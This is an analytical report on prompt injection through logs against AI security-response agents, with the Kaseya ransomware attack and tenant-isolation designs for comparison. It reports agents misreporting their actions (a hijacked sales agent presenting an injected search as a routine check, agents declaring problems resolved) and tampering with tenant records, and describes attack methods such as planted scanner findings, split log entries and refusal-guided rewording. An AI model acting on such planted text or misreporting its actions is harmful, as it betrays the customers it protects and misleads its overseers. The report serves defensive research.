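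Another model judged whether the agent's proposed fix matched the attacker's, and a match counted as a successful attack whether or not anyone carried out the fix. In a service where people approve each action, the attack would still have to get past an analyst. Pasquini and colleagues found that the agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which the attacker did not know. These details make it easier to get past the analyst, who would find them correct if they checked.

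### Why one model scored both 0% and 90%

In August 2026 the Israeli company Tenet Security presented an attack called GhostJacking at the DEF CON security conference. The main version involves Cloudflare, whose firewall filters web traffic for many organisations. When the firewall blocks a malicious request, it logs the request word for word, including any text the attacker put in it. An analyst later asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistakes the planted text for a finding from a security scanner and tries to fix the problem by changing the organisation's domain records, which redirects the organisation's web traffic and email to the attacker. The agent then reports that the problem is resolved.

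Tenet says the Ghostjacking attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never copied a planted command in LogJack.

Both figures can be right because the tests differed. Shah ran the same prewritten attacks on every model, so LogJack measures resistance to attacks prepared in advance. Tenet needed only one attack that worked, and it could adapt the wording to its target. In one lab test, it had one AI session attack another, using clues from each refusal to find wording the target would accept. Tenet's result is therefore closer to what a determined attacker could achieve against a known product.

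The agents also had different jobs and tools. Shah gave each model a short prompt and a way to run commands. Claude Code is a finished product with its own instructions, and the Cloudflare attack requires an agent that can read the firewall's records and change the domain's settings. The planted text in that attack contained a request for a change that looked like a natural last step in the review.

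The two tests also counted success differently. Shah's strict measure required the agent's first dangerous command to match the planted one exactly. The 90% figure refers to domain takeover, which an agent could achieve with a command it wrote itself. This difference can explain only part of the gap, because Sonnet 4.6 ran a dangerous command of any kind in just 19.4% of Shah's trials.

Shah's figure is better supported. The press reports do not say how many runs Tenet made. If it made only ten, nine successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Tenet also sells protection for AI agents, so it has a reason to publicise the most alarming result. Even a rate of about 55% would be far too high for an agent that can reroute a company's email.

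In another version of the attack, one agent passes planted advice to another. Sentry collects error reports from software, and an outsider can send it a fake report containing a fake fix by using a key that many websites expose in their public code. Sentry's own agent, Seer, analyses the report and presents the fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent that relies on Seer then runs the attacker's program. A coordinating agent at a security provider could be misled in the same way.

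### Prompts and repeated attempts

The analyst's wording can determine whether planted text takes over an agent, even when the model, the planted text and the tools stay the same. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) tested a forensic agent connected to Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many computers and can run commands on them. The planted text was in a scheduled task, a program set to run at fixed times, on a compromised Windows computer. It was written to look like an administrator's order to report that the computer was clean.

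Nakajima ran 800 trials with four models and four versions of the analyst's request. With the open model Qwen3-235B, the attack failed in all 50 trials when the request listed each step and specified a fixed data format for the answer. It succeeded in all 50 trials with each of two looser requests, and in 49 of 50 with a casual one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack never succeeded with the strictest or the most casual request, but it succeeded in 34% of trials with one of the two requests in between.

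Nakajima attributes the low rates to the fixed format. But the strict request was also longer and gave the agent a more precise task, so the format may not be the only cause. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, false claims of authority still succeeded with 33% of labels when the model's answers had to fit a template.

Repeated attempts can also raise an attack's success rate. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an attack on a restricted coding agent failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

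If each attempt had the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 17.8%, this formula reaches 78.6% after about eight attempts. In Anthropic's tests it took 200, so the attempts were far from independent. Attacks probably succeeded quickly on some targets and almost never on others. An attacker who writes to logs can try again with each web request, so a single-attempt rate understates the danger, though the formula would overstate it.

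A hijack rate therefore applies only to the tested combination of model, prompt, tools, attack and number of attempts. If a provider says its agent runs on a model with a 0% hijack rate, the customer still needs to know how the provider tested that agent.

### Agents with a responder's tools

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested actions that are closer to a managed security provider's work than commands on a cloud system are. It gave four models tools to isolate a computer, block an internet domain and reset a user's account. In each simulated incident, an intruder started with a phishing email and worked towards stealing data while the agent investigated. Barnes ran 40 incidents with each model.

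Barnes counted text planted in the incidents as successful when the agent used a tool on something that appeared only in that text, such as a particular computer or domain. Obvious orders worked in 0% to 7% of cases, depending on the model, and complex or multilingual text worked in 0% to 10%. Text that fitted the incident worked more often, in 15% to 25% of cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% of incidents, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often contained harmless targets too. Planted text was present throughout, so it is unclear from this experiment how many of these errors would have happened without it. A provider investigating a wrongly isolated computer would also have difficulty telling an ordinary mistake from a hijack, since both can leave similar records.

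OpenSec is a simulation, but Nguyen tested a real detection and response system in which a model reads logs and can change firewall rules without human approval. Nguyen uses the term "actuator hijacking" for an attack in which text in the logs leads the system to take a harmful action with its own privileges. The attacker only has to cause logged activity on a computer the system monitors, and doesn't need access to the security system itself.

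Three of eight attack scenarios succeeded without defences, and none succeeded with the full defence. In one successful attack, the system blocked the network's own gateway, the device that connects it to other networks. The defence is an action gate that checks where the details of each action come from. For example, an address to block must come from a trusted field in the record, never from the model's free-text reasoning. Addington's Agent-Lock design also places checks outside the model.

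Nguyen's test is valuable because it used a real loop all the way from log to firewall, but it covered only one model and one installation. Even if the eight scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers might try, zero successes in eight trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as 37%. The list of attack types includes "blast-radius leverage" and "context bleed", which sound relevant to shared services, but the test did not involve separate customers.

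### Why input filters miss planted log text

In LogJack, commercial and open-source filters did badly at screening logs for planted instructions before the agent read them. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attacks, Google's Model Armor caught none, and ProtectAI's open-source filter caught one and also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of the agent's tools.

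All the filters that could inspect the text detected the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log format. According to Shah, timestamps, service names and error messages make the text look like ordinary operational data. Many of the attacks were also worded as repair notes between engineers rather than as orders to the model.

Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with different attacks. Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted text, while a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean data, so a provider that tracked only false alarms would not have noticed the filters were failing.

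Attackers can also split their text across several log entries, which defeats a filter that examines one entry at a time. When Karanjai and colleagues tried this, the model combined the pieces, and the attack succeeded 76.4% of the time.

Pasquini and colleagues had more success with a defence that removes outsiders' text. Before the agent starts work, their tool sends harmless marker text through the application to find which log fields outsiders can control. It then replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User 12". When they repeated their attacks with this defence, none succeeded. They also ran the agent three times on each of 12 fault-finding tasks without an attack. It succeeded in 18 of the 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it.

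This would be harder to apply at a security provider. An agent investigating an intrusion often needs the attacker's own file names and command lines as evidence, while one investigating a broken web service can usually manage without knowing what a visitor typed. The two demonstration applications also needed a total of 96 templates to recognise the affected log entries, and a managed provider receives logs from far more kinds of software. Even perfect removal of planted text would not stop the false evidence described earlier.

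Log systems can shorten or rewrite fields, so some planted text may never reach the agent. Seymour's DEF CON 2026 poster, *Poisoning the SOC*, lists the attacker-controlled fields that survive in a production log system and tests whether text in them steers the agents built on that system. Experiments that place the text directly in the model's prompt skip the log system's processing and may overstate how often an attack would work.

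### What newer models change

Newer models resist general prompt injection much better. The Decoder reports figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. Attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

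Nobody appears to have published success rates for planted log text against these models. The general tests are encouraging, but in experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, a plausible false diagnosis succeeded 89.2% of the time, while ordinary prompt injection in the same logs had a 0% success rate. A model that has learned to reject instructions unrelated to its task can still accept bad advice about that task.

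The security company Reco describes a newer model failing in a sales system. A note in one company's record contained an instruction to look up a different company's deals. The agent, running Claude Fable, had instructions to treat record contents as data and to flag any embedded instructions. It ran the search anyway and described it to the user as a check to avoid interfering with an existing deal. This is one example from a vendor's blog, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

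### From one customer to the next

Reco's example only resembles a crossing between customers. Text in one company's record led the agent to another's, but both records belonged to the same seller, and the agent only read data. The hijacked agent in Nakajima's demonstration went further by listing the other computers connected to Velociraptor and running the attacker's program on one of them, a Linux machine. Those computers all belonged to one laboratory, but if a provider connected several customers' computers to one such tool, with one set of permissions, the same sequence could presumably reach a second customer.

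The experiments show that the first step is practical. In several of them, a stranger with no login could steer an agent by sending requests to a public service. Agents sometimes went on to do what the attacker wanted, including with the kinds of tools that managed security providers use.

They cannot give the probability that an attack on one customer will damage another. For any one of the paths described earlier, that probability has two parts:

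$$P(\text{damage elsewhere}) = P(\text{hijack}) \times P(\text{damage elsewhere} \mid \text{hijack})$$

The experiments estimate the first part, mostly for older models and test systems. The second depends on how the provider has connected its customers. Baig and colleagues' hotel trials suggest it could be close to 1 when an agent with a shared login asks for the wrong customer. If the agent's login works for only one customer, that path is closed even if every hijack succeeds.

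Providers could measure both parts on their own systems, but public results are scarce. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy (2026)* notes that Microsoft reported no results on hostile telemetry for Guided Response, which uses language models to drive security tools. LevelBlue, a managed security provider, has demonstrated planted log text in three services but calls these demonstrations only proofs of concept.

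## What attacks through service providers have done to their customers

Criminals have repeatedly harmed many customers at once by taking over a provider's remote management tool. Unlike the hijacking experiments, these attacks provide some real figures for how far damage spreads from one provider to its customers. The best documented attack took place on 2 July 2021 and used Kaseya VSA.

### The tool and its flaws

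The software company Kaseya sold its VSA software mainly to managed service providers. According to *Report DIVD-2021-00002* (Janssen, 2021), a provider could use VSA for almost any administrative job on its customers' computers, such as installing software, applying updates, adding users or making backups. A small client program on each computer ran commands from a VSA server. Some providers ran their own "on-premises" servers, while others used servers Kaseya ran in its cloud.

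In early 2021 Wietse Boonstra, a volunteer at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), came across Kaseya's VSA while testing a large company's security. Janssen (2022) recounts that Boonstra got a trial copy from Kaseya by posing as a provider's employee, and soon found serious flaws. DIVD, which looks for security holes and warns the people at risk, reported seven flaws to Kaseya in April and kept the details secret while Kaseya worked on them.

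Kaseya fixed several of the flaws in April and May but took longer to fix the most serious one, which leaked login credentials. *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure* (Breedijk, 2021) records that Kaseya fixed it on the cloud servers on 26 June. Six days later, before Kaseya had fixed the on-premises version, criminals exploited the flaw. They were affiliates of REvil, a Russia-linked group that supplied ransomware to others. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. It remains unknown how the affiliates learned of the flaw.

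### From the first packets to the launch

The attackers combined three weaknesses, according to ITPro Today's *Attacks on Kaseya Servers Led to Ransomware in Less Than 2 Hours*. One got them past the login, another let them upload files, and a third let them run commands on the server. The first weakness, according to Huntress' *The Hunt to Find Origins of Kaseya's VSA Mass Ransomware Incident*, was in a web page for downloading the client program, which let in anyone who supplied a managed computer's identifier and left out the password.

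The timeline below combines these two accounts with those of Cisco Talos (2021), a security research group, and Kaseya (2021).

| Time on 2 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:09 | Earliest suspicious VSA activity that Huntress observed |
| 14:31 | Earliest attack command that Cisco Talos observed |
| 14:48 | First attack packets in the providers' logs that Huntress collected |
| 16:30 | Compromised servers send out the ransomware |
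| About 18:00 | Kaseya learns of a possible attack |
| By about 19:00 | Kaseya shuts off access to VSA |
| 20:11 | Kaseya publishes advice to shut down all VSA servers |

Preparation for the attack may have started well before 14:48, the starting point for the usual claim that it took less than two hours. Huntress found in one provider's records that an unfamiliar client had registered with the server at about 05:00 UTC, in the middle of the American night, and was later deleted. The attackers could have used such a client to obtain a valid identifier, but Huntress could not prove that they did.

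Once inside a server, the attackers deleted its web logs and administrator accounts, and scheduled a job for every computer that server managed (Huntress' *Recap* describes the files they used). Providers therefore lost control of the tool they needed to stop the job. The attackers named the job "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix" (Beaumont, 2021, *Kaseya supply chain attack delivers mass ransomware event to US companies*), and customers' computers treated it as an ordinary update from their own provider.

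All the compromised servers started the job within the same second. Sophos' *Independence Day* describes a built-in delay of 5,693 seconds, about 95 minutes, in one copy of the command. The delay differed between victims, seemingly because it was a countdown to a fixed start time and the attackers reached the servers at different times. Counting back 95 minutes from the 16:30 start gives 14:55, just after the first packets, which fits a countdown better than Sophos' view that the delay was random.

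Antivirus software missed the first stage because Kaseya required users to exclude its client software's folders from scanning. The fake update arrived in one of those folders, and the client software ran it with system-level privileges. The update switched off several Microsoft Defender protections, then loaded the ransomware through an old but genuine copy of Microsoft's antivirus program. Sophos says its ransomware protection could still block the encryption despite the exclusions, because it watches for encryption wherever it happens.

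Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* says the attackers used VSA's standard functions and that the company found no sign of malicious changes to the code. In effect, the VSA server was a confused deputy with authority over every computer it managed. The CyberWire's *The Kaseya ransomware attack* quotes the security company eSentire, which believed attackers had used VSA in a similar way in 2018 to install cryptocurrency-mining software.

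### Between 13 and 25 customers per provider

Early counts of victims in the Kaseya ransomware attack rose quickly. *Kaseya VSA Users Hit by Ransomware* (Mertens, 2021) reported on the first evening that customers of four managed security providers had ransomware. *Kaseya Supply Chain Attack on MSPs Sees REvil Ransomware Delivered* (NetSec.News) reported that Huntress was soon tracking about 20 providers and more than 1,000 of their customers. Sophos wrote of "hundreds of businesses".

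On 5 July Kaseya said that attackers had breached about 50 of its 35,000 direct customers and that the damage had reached between 800 and 1,500 businesses those customers served. Its technical account gave upper limits of 60 direct customers and 1,500 of the businesses they served. Packet Storm's *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks* puts the number of direct customers at exactly 54. Huntress later estimated 50 to 60 providers and 1,500 to 2,000 of their customers. These estimates are not far from Kaseya's, although Kaseya had a commercial reason to prefer low figures and its press release called the impact "greatly overstated".

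Security experts told ITPro Today that REvil had probably inflated its claim to have infected more than a million devices. The claim is hard to believe because even with 2,000 victim organisations, it would mean an average of more than 500 devices each, and many of the businesses that Kaseya's customers served had fewer than 30 employees.

Dividing Kaseya's estimate of downstream businesses by 60 gives the number of affected customers per provider:

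$$\frac{800}{60}\approx 13 \qquad\qquad \frac{1500}{60}=25$$

With 54 direct customers instead of 60, the average ranges from 15 to 28. Huntress's higher estimate gives 25 to 40. Some of the 54 may have been companies that ran VSA only for their own computers, in which case the average for actual providers was higher. The number also varied widely between providers. JustTech, a provider in Maryland, had about 120 affected customers, according to MSSP Alert.

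These providers seem to have had fewer affected customers each than the average VSA provider had customers overall. Kaseya said its users managed 800,000 to 1,000,000 businesses, and Huntress counted about 17,000 managed service providers among those users, which gives an average of 47 to 59 businesses per provider. The attackers may have hit smaller providers than average, or the ransomware may have failed at some customers. The figures are too rough to tell.

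### Why most exposed servers escaped

At the start of the attack, DIVD could see about 2,200 vulnerable VSA servers on the internet. If each of the 54 breached customers had one server, the attackers took over about 2.5% of those servers.

Each on-premises server managed only its own provider's customers, so breaking into one provider's server gave the attackers no control over another provider's customers. They had to attack each server separately, but they could automate this, so the separation doesn't fully explain why they stopped at about 50.

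Huntress suspected that needing a client identifier had slowed the attackers down. Each server accepted only its own identifiers, which were random 15-character strings. The logs showed no failed guesses, so the attackers apparently had valid identifiers in advance. Breaking into a computer at each provider to get one would explain the small number of victims, but Huntress found no evidence of this. If the attackers instead registered a new client, as the records from 05:00 suggest, they could have done the same on many more servers.

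Others have suggested that the attackers feared how governments would react, or did not realise how much they could reach. Marcus Murray of the Swedish security company TrueSec told Robertson and Turton (2021) that the attackers had chosen their victims opportunistically in the Swedish cases his company investigated. There is little evidence for any of these explanations, and the low share of servers hit may be partly due to luck.

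Separate servers kept each break-in small, but they also made repairs slower. Kaseya could repair its cloud servers itself, and did so six days before the attack. Providers that ran their own servers had to wait for a release and then install it, which left about 2,200 servers exposed.

### The shutdown

Kaseya shut down its cloud servers and told providers to switch off their own. It said this response saved thousands of businesses. The Record's *Kaseya zero-day involved in ransomware attack, patches coming* likewise reports that the attack could have been much worse without the shutdown. Huntress disagrees. The ransomware had gone out at 16:30 UTC, about an hour and a half before Kaseya heard of the attack, so the shutdown came too late for providers whose servers the attackers already controlled. Kaseya itself said its cloud servers weren't vulnerable.

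Both views can be right. The shutdown cannot explain why the first strike was small, but it may have prevented a second one against the vulnerable servers that were still running. *Kaseya Case Update 2* (Gevers, 2021) reports that by 4 July the number visible on the internet had fallen from over 2,200 to fewer than 140. DIVD had used scans it had been running since April to give Kaseya a list of the addresses and customer numbers of those who had not responded, and Kaseya phoned them. Without the list, Kaseya would have had more trouble finding the servers still at risk.

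About two hours after the first incidents, Huntress's engineers had worked out a "vaccine", a harmless change to a computer that would keep the ransomware from running properly. Huntress sent it out quickly through its own software on partners' computers, using the same kind of access to many customers that the attackers had just abused. It knew that the attackers could easily change the ransomware to avoid the vaccine, and that its own program might be mistaken for the malicious one, which had the same file name. It judged that the likely benefit was worth the risk.

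### Coop's tills and the long recovery

Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, had no VSA server of its own, but its supplier Visma Esscom used Kaseya's software to manage servers and devices for several Swedish businesses. According to Retail Insight Network, Coop first noticed trouble at about 18:30 local time (16:30 UTC), when the attack was launched. Tills and self-service checkouts stopped working, and Coop closed nearly all of its roughly 800 stores. The Record's *Supermarket chain Coop closes 800 stores following Kaseya ransomware attack* says that only five stayed open.

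Coop needed days of manual work at hundreds of sites to undo the effects of a job the attackers had started in one second. Most stores were still closed on Monday, SecurityWeek reported. By Tuesday about 550 were open, many taking payment only through a phone app (The Nomad Today). Coop eventually reopened them all after hundreds of technicians worked in shifts to update the tills, according to bakenet.eu's *Coop Sweden*.

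Kaseya's own customers also faced a long wait. Kaseya's *Important Notice August 4th, 2021* (2021) shows that the company released the fix for on-premises servers on 11 July and had all cloud customers back online early on 12 July. Providers that used the cloud service went more than nine days without their main management tool, although Kaseya found no evidence that attackers had compromised any of them. Owners of on-premises servers also had to clear queued jobs before restarting, and Kaseya supplied a tool for this. Some owners told Huntress that they had found remnants of the attackers' jobs when they switched their servers back on.

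On 21 July Kaseya obtained a key that could decrypt every victim's files, and said it had paid no ransom. The FBI had already held a key from REvil's servers for nearly three weeks. *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2021) summarises a Washington Post report that the FBI withheld it to avoid alerting the group before a planned operation against it. Kaseya's key came too late to save JustTech much work, because the company had already begun restoring its customers' systems from scratch.

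US authorities charged a Ukrainian man, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, with carrying out the ransomware attack on Kaseya (US Department of Justice, *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya*). A court later sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison for more than 2,500 ransomware attacks (US Department of Justice).

### Other attacks through providers

Criminals have reached providers' customers in several ways. In January 2025, an administrator at a managed service provider received a fake login alert for ScreenConnect, ConnectWise's remote management tool. Sophos' *Qilin affiliates spear-phish MSP ScreenConnect admin, targeting customers downstream* describes how the attackers captured the administrator's credentials and launched Qilin ransomware against the provider's customers. In another 2025 case, attackers entered a provider's SimpleHelp tool and spread DragonForce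 ransomware. Sophos says with medium confidence in *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers* that the attackers used a chain of flaws made public that January.

Several more cases followed in 2026. Alspach's (2026) *N-able N-central Flaw Sees Exploitation* describes attacks through a flaw that gave outsiders administrator control of N-central, N-able's remote management tool. In October, someone used a stolen credential belonging to ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service to enter customers' Microsoft 365 tenants, according to Burke's (2026) *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact*. In November, attackers broke into at least six providers through ScreenConnect and used its command feature to install their own remote access programs on customers' computers. Capstone Technologies Group's *ScreenConnect Attacks Breach MSPs and Impact Dozens of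 Organizations* gives the numbers for that case.

| Case | Way in | Customers affected | Timing and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas local governments, 2019 | Their managed service provider | More than 20 | Attacks on or about 16 August |
| ScreenConnect and Qilin, 2025 | Phished administrator | Customers of one provider | Ransomware followed the theft of the login |
| SimpleHelp and DragonForce, 2025 | Probably known software flaws | Several; Sophos did not disclose how many | Sophos's software blocked encryption at one customer |
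| N-central, July and August 2026 | Flaw giving administrator control | One seen by Huntress by 3 August | Emergency fix two days after the investigation began |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup, October 2026 | Stolen service credential | Providers still checking on 21 October | ConnectWise suspended the service and planned a return in stages |
| ScreenConnect, November 2026 | Access to at least six providers' tools | 47 organisations, 286 computers | Attackers left their own remote access programs behind |

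The November ScreenConnect attacks reached at most eight customers per provider on average, and about six computers per customer. A provider's tool could reach far more of both. The attackers may have picked their targets, or defenders may have interrupted them.

The table cannot show how often such attacks happen, because many providers have good reason not to disclose them. Techzine's *DragonForce attacks MSP and spreads ransomware to customers* notes that Sophos did not name the provider. The counts in most rows are also minimums, since a victim may take weeks to find an intruder who has not yet encrypted anything.

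Fixing N-central did not end the attackers' access. N-able's first repair closed one route to the flaw but missed another. Heaton (2026), in *Your IT provider's remote access is the way in*, explains that the attackers also set up tunnels on managed computers, which connect to an external service and receive instructions from it. Updating the N-central server does not close a tunnel already running on a customer's computer. In November, a researcher published more than 30 new flaws in N-central and attacks began shortly afterwards, according to Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Target N-central Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches*.

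The DragonForce attack is the clearest case of a customer's own defences limiting the harm. The attackers took over the provider's tool and used it to deliver ransomware to several networks. One customer's computers had separate protection that did not depend on that tool, and this protection stopped the encryption there.

### What carries over to response agents

A response agent whose login covers many customers has the same kind of shared authority as a VSA server. The ConnectWise Cloud Backup case is an even closer match, because the attacker used one service's credential to enter separate organisations' tenants. In both cases, the customers' systems could not detect that an attacker was using the provider's authority.

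A hijacked agent would also benefit from customers' trust in the provider's channel. Kaseya's users had excluded its folders from scanning, so their antivirus software ignored the fake update. A security provider's command to isolate a computer may get even less scrutiny, because checking for suspicious commands is the provider's job. Faulty security updates have disabled computers through similar channels even without an attacker. An agent that can disable accounts might also lock out the administrators who would otherwise stop it, much as the attackers locked administrators out of the VSA servers.

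Response agents can act at least as fast as the Kaseya attackers. Kaseya learned of the 2021 attack about 90 minutes after it began, whereas Sophos's fully automated responses follow 89 seconds after a case opens. Huntress first learned of the attack when three providers contacted it within half an hour of one another, but a false "safe" verdict would not prompt such calls.

The Kaseya attackers could run any program on the customers' computers, but a response agent usually has a short list of actions, none of which encrypts files. This makes a hijacked agent less useful to a ransomware gang, which earns money by selling the decryption key. The gang might still use the agent to hide an ordinary attack.

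An agent limited to a short list of actions can still do serious harm. Coop's stores closed because their tills stopped working, and an agent that isolated every till from the network could have closed many of the same stores. The provider could probably have reversed the isolation from its console within hours, without sending technicians to each store. Most of this advantage in recovery disappears if the agent can also run commands through a remote shell or a remote management tool.

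Agents also follow an attacker's instructions less reliably than managed computers do. According to The Cyber Post, a managed computer carried out whatever the VSA server requested. The hijacking experiments showed that an agent that reads planted text may ignore it, report it or do something the attacker did not expect. An attacker who had to hijack a separate agent at each customer could not count on all of them acting, let alone in the same second.

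This unpredictability protects customers only while a model makes a separate decision for each one. When customers share a verdict, the attacker needs to fool only one agent. Ordinary software at the other customers then acts on that verdict as reliably as VSA's client ran the fake update.

An attack on an AI agent may be easier to start than the Kaseya attack was. The Kaseya attackers needed flaws in the server software that most defenders did not know about, and Kaseya eventually fixed those flaws with an update. An attacker can plant text in a log without such a flaw, and updates may never fully fix the weakness this exploits. But the Kaseya attackers could delete the server's logs, while someone who only plants text usually can't delete the provider's copy, so investigators have a better chance of finding out what the agent read.

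The ratio of 13 to 25 customers per provider comes mostly from small firms that each ran a separate server, so it is a poor guide to the largest managed security services. Sophos's 40,000 customers are more than a thousand times the number affected at the average provider in the Kaseya attack. How many of them a single hijacked agent could reach depends on where the provider puts boundaries inside its service, and those boundaries are much harder for an outsider to see than 2,200 separate servers on the internet.

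## Tying each agent run to one customer

A provider can stop an agent from acting at the wrong customer by giving each run (the work on one case, from alert to report) access to only one customer's systems. This doesn't make the model any harder to hijack, and a hijacked agent can still send any request the attacker wants. But a request aimed at another customer fails because the run's credential doesn't work there. The hard part is making sure that this limit doesn't depend on anything the model writes.

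### From a billing file to the wrong cloud account

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts the case that gave the confused deputy its name. It happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler, which turned customers' code into runnable programs, had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it, much as the print service described earlier could overwrite the payroll.

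Hardy blamed the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had its own permission for the folder and the user's permission for the user's files, but the operating system gave it no way to specify which one to use. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users had good reasons to write to that folder and the list of sensitive files kept growing. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and grant access to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it.

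A service that works for many customers can make the same mistake with their accounts. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets a customer create a "role", a set of permissions that an outside company can use. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes an attack on a fictional company, Example Corp, which monitors many customers' cloud spending.

1. The victim creates a role that trusts Example Corp, and tells Example Corp the role's name.
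2. The attacker signs up as an ordinary customer and gives the victim's role name as his own. Role names aren't secret, so he may have guessed it.
3. He asks Example Corp to look at "his" account.
4. Example Corp takes on the role and enters the victim's account. AWS allows this because the request really does come from Example Corp.

An external ID stops the attack at step 4. Example Corp generates a different identifier for each customer, say 12345 for the victim and 67890 for the attacker. The victim sets its role to accept only requests that carry 12345. If the attacker supplies the victim's role name, Example Corp's software still attaches the attacker's identifier, 67890, so AWS refuses the request.

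AWS lets anyone with permission to view the role see the external ID, so it doesn't work like a password. It protects customers because Example Corp generates and attaches it, and customers cannot change it. AWS also tells providers to try each new role without the correct ID, and not to store the role if the attempt succeeds.

*AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, by the security company Praetorian, covers 90 vendors, most of them cloud security companies. It reports that 37% had implemented the external ID incorrectly, for example by letting customers edit it. At a further 15%, the web page showed a fixed ID but the server accepted an altered one. The survey is some years old and Praetorian tried to warn the vendors, so these shares may have fallen.

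An external ID stops one customer from passing off another's account as their own, but it does not by itself contain a hijacked response agent. The provider knows every customer's ID, so an agent that could choose which one to attach could enter any customer's account. Software outside the model therefore has to choose the ID, based on where the work came from.

### The procedure for one alert

In *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants*, AWS presents a sample design for AI assistants that serve many clinics and hospitals on shared servers. The design is a demonstration without results from attacks on it, but the code shows where each check happens. A security provider could adapt the design as follows.

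1. **Fix the customer's identity.** The provider's software takes it from the authenticated connection that delivered the alert, such as the customer account that the EDR software reports to. It ignores company names in the alert's text, which an attacker may have written. In AWS's design, a signed login token names the clinic, and the platform verifies the token before any agent code runs.
2. **Start a separate run.** The agent begins with an empty prompt and receives only this customer's data. AWS gives each session its own small virtual machine.
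3. **Issue a short-lived credential for that customer only.** AWS's expires after 900 seconds. If the investigation takes longer, the program that started the run issues another for the same customer.
4. **Reject any tool call that names another customer.** An action gate outside the model does this before the tool acts.
5. **Destroy the working context.** The provider deletes the prompt, temporary files and credential, and keeps the report and evidence in that customer's own case file.

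The rule in step 4 is short:

$$\text{allow}(a) \iff \text{owner}(\text{target}(a)) = c$$

Here *a* is the proposed action and *c* is the customer from step 1. The gate looks up the target's owner in the provider's inventory because a call can identify a customer indirectly. For example, a tool that takes only a device number can still reach the clinic if the device belongs to the clinic.

The gate should refuse a call that names the wrong customer rather than correct it. Suppose the agent is working on the garden centre's case and asks to isolate RECEPTION-PC at the clinic. If the gate changed "clinic" to "garden centre", it would cut off the garden centre's own RECEPTION-PC. A refusal is also a useful alarm, since an agent on the garden centre's case has little reason to name the clinic.

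AWS's sample has some gaps that a security provider would need to close. The agent's own program requests the short-lived credential and specifies the clinic. The issuer requires a clinic name but accepts any name. The program copies the name from the verified token, so a model that only writes text can't change it, but an agent that can run commands on its own machine might request a credential for a different clinic. In Baig and colleagues' trials, agents similarly tampered with the stored record of which hotel they were serving.

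The provider can close this gap by issuing credentials from outside the agent's virtual machine. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* describes an arrangement in which the server that runs the tools obtains the credential, so the agent doesn't need to hold it. That server must read the customer's identity from the signed token, not from the agent's message.

Another rule in the sample lets small clinics look up patient records only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. The model is supposed to check the time and report the hour to the gateway, which accepts it without verifying it. A hijacked model could report any hour. The same weakness is far more serious when the model reports which customer it is working for.

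### One attack, two designs

Google's security operations platform has Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools in which the model supplies the customer ID. The example calls in Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* include this ID, and one tool can run response actions such as isolating a computer or blocking an address. Google's *Chronicle Security Operations (SecOps) MCP Server* documents a version that customers run themselves. Each of its tools, including one that turns sets of detection rules on or off, accepts an optional customer ID.

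Google Cloud's *Configure MCP* tells users of one Google product to have the model remember their customer ID so that calls are routed correctly. Another Google guide recommends putting the ID in a context file or the model's standing instructions.

This is reasonable for a company with a single ID. Google also checks the caller's permissions, so a request with the wrong ID fails if the login covers only one customer. A provider whose login covers hundreds of customers lacks that protection.

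In the earlier attack, the attacker plants text in the garden centre's logs claiming that the clinic's booking server is part of the same incident.

| Stage | The model fills in the customer | Software outside the model fixes the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The run starts | The instructions give the garden centre's ID, but the login covers all three customers | The launcher identifies the garden centre from the alert's source and issues a credential for it alone |
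| The agent believes the planted text | It puts the clinic's ID in the isolation call | It asks to isolate the booking server, and the tool has no customer field |
| The tool checks the call | The login covers the clinic, so the call goes through | The garden centre has no such server, so the call fails |
| Result | The clinic loses its booking server | The clinic is unaffected, and the provider has a failed call to investigate |

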